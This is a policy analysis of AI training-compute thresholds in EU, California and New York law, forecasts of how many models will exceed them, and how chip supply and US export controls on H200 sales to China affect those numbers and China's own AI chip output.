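AI companies already own far more chips than they need to cross the compute thresholds that lawmakers have chosen. A 100-day training run needs about 2,900 H100-equivalents (H100e) to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 29,000 to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP that California and New York use. Chipmakers had sold about 15 million H100e by the start of 2026. A chip shortage can reduce the number of developers who train such large models and delay the first models above much higher thresholds, but it can't keep the biggest companies below the current thresholds.

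### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and classifies it as posing systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can also classify a model this way if it used less compute but has equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers of these models have additional duties to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to the online summary *EU AI Act*. A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

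California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies to a developer once it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. The developer must then publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

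New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and revenue limit as California's. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

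Two US federal rules also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither is still in effect. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, placed requirements on "controlled models" above the same threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

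### How many chips does a training run need?

Let C be the training compute, R a chip's rated speed, u the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and t the length of the run in seconds. Then

chips = C ÷ (R × u × t).

An H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, assuming about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation. The table uses these figures, and its fourth column shows how long a typical AI data centre with 100,000 H100e would take.

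| Training compute | H100e for a 100-day run | Share of January 2026 stock | Time on 100,000 H100e | Used as a threshold by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.02% | 3 days | EU |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.2% | 29 days | California, New York |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1.9% | 290 days | No law described here |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million | 19% | 8 years | No law described here |

As chips get faster, developers need fewer of them to reach a given compute threshold. Nvidia's 2026 accelerators average nearly four H100e each, so about 100 NVL72 racks would be enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

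These numbers are accurate only to within a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%, so a 10²⁶-operation run would need 19,000 to 58,000 H100e. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the California and New York definitions count operations regardless of format. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore cross the threshold with about half as many chips.

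For most developers, money is a bigger obstacle than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network, so 29,000 would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. Renting them for 100 days would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour. If a shortage doubled the rental price, the same run would cost $280 million. The largest AI companies could easily pay that, but some start-ups could not. Scarcity affects which models cross today's thresholds mainly by raising the price of compute, so fewer developers can afford it.

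Supply matters more directly for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest AI company owns 20% of the world's compute and can use 40% of its chips for a single run, the world's stock would have to reach about 36 million H100e before the company could do a run of that size. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, it would reach that level around February 2027. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would require a stock of about 360 million H100e, which the world would reach near the end of 2029. A year's delay in supply would push both dates back by up to a year.

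Those dates show when the chips could exist, but a developer would still have to pay for the run, complete it and release the model. Epoch AI expects the first models above 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 in its median scenario and in 2027 in its most aggressive one.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have released 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It starts with the total compute available for AI and divides it among models.

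The total grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, the yearly growth factor from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and 6.3, the yearly growth factor of recorded training compute from 2017 to 2023, with Dean's figure given three times the weight. Dean's figure combines 2.25-fold yearly growth in the chip stock with 1.5-fold yearly growth in the share of it that AI companies use.

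Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In the past, about 90% of a year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. Their simulation keeps roughly that pattern. It adds models to each size range until they use up the range's compute. They run it 1,000 times with different assumptions.

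The result depends heavily on how much of the year's training compute goes into the largest run. If the largest run takes 5%, there is room for about 56 models within a factor of ten of its size, compared with only about five if it takes 50%. Past shares give little guidance, since the largest run took 46% in 2020 and only 15% in 2022.

Epoch AI's forecast starts from investment rather than chip supply. In its median scenario, investment in the largest training cluster triples each year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. Together with better hardware and longer runs, this makes the largest run's compute grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. Epoch AI then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and assumes their sizes will be distributed as they have been since 2010.

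The table compares the two forecasts for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It treats each of Epoch AI's "by" dates as the end of the previous year, so "by 2026" means the end of 2025.

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: median (range across scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | not stated |
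| End of 2029 | not covered | 235 (61–528) |

The two forecasts' medians are close for 2026 but far apart by the end of 2027. Their agreement for 2026 is weak evidence that either is right, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Neither forecast depends much on chip supply in its early years. Epoch AI checked whether the world would have enough electricity for all the training runs it projected. In the median scenario, the runs would need about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and AI data centres already had 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025. By 2030, the runs would need about 50 of an expected 100 gigawatts. An earlier version of the scenario needed even more, so Epoch AI cut its 2030 investment assumption from $300 billion to $200 billion. Supply limits are therefore more likely to affect Epoch AI's counts for 2029 and 2030 than its count for 2026.

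The counts differ from the number of models that each law covers. Some Chinese models may never be sold in the EU or the United States, and the EU may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose, but companies that modify someone else's model can also come under the EU's rules. The database also misses many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate.

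### How have the forecasts done?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶, according to an Epoch AI count that Kumar and Manning cite. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, within Kumar and Manning's range of 32 to 64.

Both forecasts also did fairly well on past data. Kumar and Manning's ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they built their model using data from those years. Epoch AI's test is more demanding because it excluded data from the later years. Using data up to 2022, its method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five at each threshold. Using data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5.

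The counts for 2026 are harder to check because the developers of leading closed models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes one way to find candidates, which is to look for models that score at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This works less well as training becomes more efficient, since a model can then reach the same score with much less compute.

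The new California and New York laws may not do much to help outsiders learn a model's training compute. Both list what a transparency report must contain, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but neither list includes training compute. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts. The state office could also ask for compute figures, but the law does not require it to.

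### What would a year's delay change?

The simplest estimate delays Kumar and Manning's whole forecast by a year, so the count for the end of 2028 becomes the one they expected for the end of 2027. At the growth rate of 2.25 times a year, a one-year delay leaves the world with 56% less compute than planned. The table also includes the 3.3-month delay that a 20% shortfall causes. The third column assumes that counts rise linearly between year-ends.

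| Threshold | Models by end of 2028, on schedule | 3.3 months late | One year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 | about 152 | 117 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 | about 72 | 47 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 27 | about 22 | 10 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 | about 2 | 0 |

A one-year delay in chip supply reduces the number of models that cross the EU's threshold by 29% and the number that cross 10²⁷ FLOP by 63%. The effect is smaller at lower thresholds because many models have already crossed them.

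Kumar and Manning's test of slower growth, at 3.7 times a year, shows the same pattern. The median for the end of 2028 fell by 9% at 10²⁵ FLOP, 21% at 10²⁶ and 44% at 10²⁷.

Shifting the whole forecast to account for a chip shortage could overstate the shortage's effect, because developers can give training a larger share of their chips or run older chips for longer. But a shortage could also leave the remaining chips with fewer companies. The largest training run would then use a bigger share of all training compute, and fewer developers could train models close to its size.

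A chip shortage also takes time to affect how many models cross a threshold. Epoch AI found that developers published models trained on a new Nvidia chip an average of ten months after the chip became available. If Rubin racks arrive in early 2027 instead of late 2026, the delay would therefore mainly affect models released in late 2027 or later.

### Why training compute and chip supply can diverge

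More efficient training lets developers reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. According to Epoch AI, estimates of the yearly factor range from 1.8 to 5.3, so the 2028 figure could be from 7 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵.

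Some strong models are already below the thresholds. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out of its definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

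Reinforcement learning raises the compute behind a model without a new initial training run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold in California and New York. Forecasts can miss this crossing because Epoch AI counts only models with a new initial run. For example, it counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, as one model.

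Serving users competes with training for the same chips. Dean expected the share of compute spent on training to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, while the economic model GATE puts it at 70% for 2027 and 2028. The two may define training differently, since GATE may count research experiments as training. If training gets 20% of compute instead of Kumar and Manning's 30%, it has a third less compute, the same reduction that a six-month delay in chip supply would cause.

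### Should the threshold move with the largest model?

A law could cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's so far, instead of using a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. By contrast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows faster every year. A regulator with a fixed budget would find it much easier to plan for the relative rule.

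The steady count follows almost directly from the way Kumar and Manning built their model. Let T be the year's total training compute and L the share that goes to the largest run. About 0.9 × T goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and a typical model in that group is √10 times smaller than the largest, or about 0.32 × L × T. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

number of models ≈ 2.8 ÷ L.

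T cancels out of the formula, so twice as many chips would mean larger models but the same number of them near the top. If L is 16%, about the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, the formula gives 18 models, close to the result of their simulation. The forecast of 14 to 16 models is therefore only as reliable as the guess about L. A chip shortage would change the number only if it changed how concentrated training is.

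Supply would still affect how long a moving rule covers each model. Suppose the largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which sets the rule's threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run's compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, the rule stops covering a model of 10²⁶ FLOP after about five and a half months. If a chip shortage stops that growth for a year, the same model stays covered for a year longer.

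That example also shows the main weakness of a moving threshold, which is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor trains a bigger one. If the danger comes from what a model can do, an absolute threshold makes more sense, and more efficient training may even be a reason to lower it. A moving threshold fits better when the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody knows yet.

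A moving limit is also harder to apply than a fixed one, because developers would need to know the size of the largest run so far, which another company may be keeping secret. A fixed number makes it easier for developers to tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and for outsiders to verify it. California asks its Department of Technology to consider both points when it reviews the definition.

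Existing laws use fixed compute thresholds that officials can review. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models at any given time, and that its membership may change.

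By that standard, the EU's threshold, which was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026, is already low. In 2023 it was a fifth of the compute used by the largest known model, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With growth of 4.6 times a year, the same proportion would put the threshold at about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Kumar and Manning expect only about two models above that level by the end of the year, compared with 77 above 10²⁵.

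California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office must include any recommended changes in its yearly reports, starting in 2028.

Fixed thresholds with yearly reviews seem the better choice as long as developers keep their training compute secret. The $500 million revenue limit also helps, because it spares small developers the heaviest duties even when cheap chips let many of them pass 10²⁶ FLOP. But regulators should not count on chip shortages to keep the number of models manageable. Even a year's delay would leave 117 models above the EU's threshold at the end of 2028, about four times as many as in April 2025.

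### MIRI's much lower limits

MIRI proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until developers can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval in advance, and inspectors could monitor or pause them. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

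MIRI chose a compute limit below that of today's leading models, although it doesn't consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict how a model's error rate falls as compute increases, but not which abilities will appear, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. It would therefore rather risk setting the limit too low than too high.

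MIRI expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and the limit also allows for progress during that time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years will achieve what a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today, which is close to the EU's threshold. After that, the agreement would restrict research into better algorithms. Without such restrictions, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would become more capable every year.

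A ban this cautious would cover much ordinary AI development. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about a million dollars. MIRI suggests exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, and would let the parties change the limits later.

Existing chips make limits this low hard to enforce. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 H100e, or 1/50,000 of the January 2026 stock. If inspectors missed one chip in every thousand, those 15,000 H100e could complete such a run in about two days, provided someone could gather and connect them. They could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months.

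MIRI proposes monitoring every cluster larger than about 16 H100s, but admits that even clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. That figure assumes each chip achieves about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, its full rated speed with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about five years, and the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP, the lower limit where monitoring starts, in about 18 days.

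A slowdown in chip production would do little to enforce such an agreement. A year's delay would leave the world with 56% fewer chips, but the remaining 6.7 million H100e could still support about 23,000 simultaneous runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcement would depend on knowing where the existing chips are and what their owners are doing with them.

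## How does chip supply affect what export controls achieve?

US export controls limit China's AI compute at three speeds. A ban on finished chips takes effect within months, a ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes effect once Chinese stockpiles run out, and a ban on manufacturing equipment takes effect over years. Chip supply also affects what American buyers lose when the government allows chip exports to China. Making a million new Nvidia H200s for export would use enough memory for about 450,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, while exporting H200s already in a warehouse would use no additional memory.

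### Chips, memory and equipment

The United States banned exports of the most capable AI chips to China in October 2022 (McGuire, 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Council on Foreign Relations). Such a ban stops new deliveries almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was selling China about 350,000 H20s a quarter before the April 2025 restriction, which left Nvidia with a $1.9 billion write-down on unsold stock.

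Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, so their disadvantage builds up as other countries add more. If China's compute stock were 10% of the rest of the world's and stopped growing, while the rest of the world's grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, the ratio would fall to 4.4% after one year and 2% after two.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent US chips in foreign data centres. A new rule restricts this, including for chips already installed. It can work faster than a ban on sales, because a data centre can rent the same chips to another customer without waiting for a factory to make new ones.

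The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the memory ban in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese companies bought heavily before it took effect. Epoch AI cannot trace 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four big US chip designers, compared with 15% the following quarter. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone. At four stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 1.75 million accelerators, or 21 months of production at a rate of a million a year.

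Equipment controls take the longest to work because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they already own. New lithography machines take more than a year to arrive, so a ban only starts to reduce output a year or two later. The loss then grows as foreign factories move to newer nodes. McGuire argues that these controls have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7 nanometres, which Nvidia last used for its A100 in 2020. He expected the best US chips to go from five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in late 2025 to 17 times by the second half of 2027. That forecast relies on the companies' published roadmaps, so if Nvidia released a generation late, the gap would stay smaller than forecast until it arrived.

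### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more and faster memory. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second,

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is the same.

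Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H200's die covers 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original chip controls. Since then, the strictest category has covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its performance density is more than three times the 5.92 threshold.

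The density limit is meant to stop designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. A quarter of an H200 die would have a TPP of about 4,000, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. Newer nodes make the density limit harder to stay under because they fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre.

A weaker category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below both, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9. It has 15% of the H200's TPP but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating text. TPP therefore greatly understates the H20's ability to run models. The licensing rule of January 2026 also sets a limit on memory bandwidth.

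### Fixed limits and late chip generations

A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best available chips each time a new generation ships. The 4,800 limit was 30% of the H100's TPP in 2022. Nvidia's Rubin has a headline speed of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 200,000, so the limit is now 2.4% of the best chip's TPP. Over those four years, the best chip's TPP grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

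When a chip generation arrives late, a fixed export limit falls behind the frontier more slowly. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP is about 35% of the B300's roughly 60,000, but only about 10% of Rubin's. If Rubin had arrived a year late, a Chinese buyer of permitted chips would have stayed closer to the frontier for another year. The average chip's performance matters as well as the best chip's, and each month that Blackwell racks ship instead of Rubin racks keeps that average lower.

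The reverse happens if the government ties the limit to the frontier. President Trump said on 20 November that he wants China to get only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best when he approved its sale in December 2025 and two behind once Rubin shipped. Under such a rule, if a new generation shipped late, its predecessor would also take longer to count as old enough to sell.

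### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of licence applications to export chips to China and Macau if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Officials previously refused such applications by default. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't.

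The exporter must certify several things, and two of them concern supply:

- Exports will not delay existing or new US orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times", and will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for US users.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received since it went on sale.

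Other conditions exclude military users, require checks on who can use the chips remotely, and require an independent US laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

The 50% cap does little to protect US buyers during a shortage because it counts all past US sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could export 500,000 even if chips were scarce at the time.

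In November the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to the existing licence requirements. It covers data centres anywhere that give companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Anyone supplying advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. Operators that already serve these companies have 90 days to get one, except for services such as shopping recommendations. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Framework.

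The 12 million limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It equals about 60 Rubins, less than one 72-GPU rack. A 100-day training run on 750 H100s would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight dated 1 December, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

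### What would new H200s cost American buyers?

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests testing the capacity condition by calculating how much memory, packaging and logic the exported chips use. The table does this for one million new H200s. It uses the assumptions from the earlier B300 example, with H200 values of 141 gigabytes of memory, one large die and a 97% packaging yield. The supply shares are for the calendar year.

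| Input | Needed for 1 million H200s | Share of 2025 world supply | B300s the same input could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (N5 family) | 24,500 | 0.6% | 460,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 36,800 | 6% | 530,000 |
| HBM | $2.2 billion | 6% | 450,000 |

If memory limits chip production, making a million H200s for China means making about 450,000 fewer B300s. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, those B300s would provide 1.1 million H100e, slightly more than the H200s do. Nvidia could then hardly meet the condition unless the extra memory came from a supplier or product line that its American customers could not use.

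Making H200s displaces far fewer other AI chips when the scarce input is one the H200 doesn't use. The H200 uses CoWoS-S, so in mid-2025, when only CoWoS-L was scarce, packaging H200s would have taken little capacity from Blackwell, though it could have competed with TPUs and Trainium. The H200 also doesn't compete directly with Rubin for N3 wafers, because it doesn't need them. But TSMC is converting N5 machines to N3, and large H200 orders could slow that work.

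The condition doesn't clearly cover memory. The part about delays covers only the exporter's own products, and the part about capacity covers only foundries. If Nvidia bought HBM that would otherwise have gone into Google's TPUs and used it in H200s for China, neither part would clearly forbid it. The condition also doesn't define a normal lead time. When buyers already wait many months, it is hard to prove that one export made the wait longer.

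Exporting finished chips does not divert manufacturing capacity, because their memory and wafers have already been used. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had finished 82% of its roughly 700,000 leftover H200s by September 2025. Exporting them could still leave American buyers with less compute if they wanted the chips, which together equalled nearly 5% of the world's compute stock. A data centre operator short of electricity would probably prefer newer chips that do more work per watt, but one with spare power might want H200s.

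Nvidia relied on new production as well as existing stock. It had stopped making H200s, but in March 2026 Jensen Huang said the supply chain was starting up again, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). By then memory was the scarcest part of an AI chip. A licence covering only existing stock would have fitted the stated aim better.

### How many H200s reached China?

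By May 2026, the US government had approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips each to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities.

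Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this figure covers all licensed Hopper products, and that Nvidia has not said how many were H200s. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands.

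Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. They may be mostly the stock from the end of 2025, but no report confirms this. Nvidia cannot have booked many of them as sales that quarter, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, barely more than the $3,480 that Epoch AI estimates for the parts. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so the chips had already got past the American controls, and Beijing was keeping them out of use.

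On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before then.

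### Do sales transfer scarce compute?

McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among four companies, they would let each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus was at the time. He wrote this before the January rule, which makes such a quantity almost impossible by capping sales to China at 50% of US sales. Nvidia would first have had to sell six million H200s in the United States, and by Huang's figures it made only about six to seven and a half million AI chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025.

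Smaller sales can still matter a lot because China starts with so little computing power. Suppose Nvidia had made and delivered a million new H200s in 2026 while memory was short. The world would have lost 1.1 million H100e of other chips, or about 3% of the stock expected at the end of the year. With the stock growing 2.25 times a year, that loss would have delayed its growth by about two weeks. China would have gained roughly four times the computing power of Huawei's 2025 output. This comparison uses McGuire's estimate of 400,000 chips and a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as an H100.

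This makes the security argument against sales to China stronger than the argument that they reduce American supply. Sales would give Chinese developers a fourfold boost while delaying American companies by only two weeks. The shortage adds to the case against new production, but China would get most of the benefit even if chips were plentiful.

### Do sales help American companies and keep China dependent?

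In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese revenue funds Nvidia's research, and that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials also hoped to slow China's push for technological independence while still denying it Blackwell and Rubin chips.

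The revenue argument is weak during a shortage, because Nvidia can use the same memory and wafers to make chips for other customers. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Kress said total revenue would not suffer because of the backlog of orders. If she is right, Chinese customers were lengthening the queue for chips more than they were raising Nvidia's income. Old stock is an exception, because Nvidia may not be able to sell it elsewhere at a good price. If supply catches up with demand, Chinese sales would again pay for research that Nvidia could not otherwise afford.

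Selling chips to China can make it dependent on them only if it is willing to buy. In late 2025, Chinese regulators were considering whether companies that wanted H200s should also have to buy domestic accelerators. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing then got permission to buy the much better H200 and left about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. It may still be holding out for Blackwell, but its behaviour fits a policy of self-reliance at least as well.

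### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Trump made this argument on 20 November, saying that if the United States does not sell chips, "they'll make them themselves". KJZZ reports that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, while his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, takes a harder line. Lutnick's department issued the November rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

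Export controls probably raise demand for Chinese chips. Chinese companies put more effort into their own accelerators after the first bans, and a customer who cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or its domestic rivals. The extra sales pay for better designs and software.

How much a ban on Nvidia's chips increases Chinese chip production depends on what limits Chinese factories. If they lack customers, the ban provides them and the factories can expand. If they lack lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), they already sell everything they can make, and more orders mainly raise prices. McGuire presents evidence that equipment and memory will be the limit for at least the next few years. Chip controls therefore encourage Chinese substitutes least while controls on memory and equipment hold. If those controls fail, the argument for selling chips to China gets stronger.

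## What limits China's own production of AI chips?

Chinese companies make far less AI compute than Nvidia, and in 2026 this is mainly because they cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects the weakness of the chips themselves to matter almost as much by 2028. Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese firms produce.

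Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators. The gap is much wider in compute, with 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favorable extremes of the confidence intervals. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, all Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's total.

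### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each supply of memory could support. The H100e figures in the table use its rating of an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, with the rest of the 880,000 assigned to the older 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
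| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
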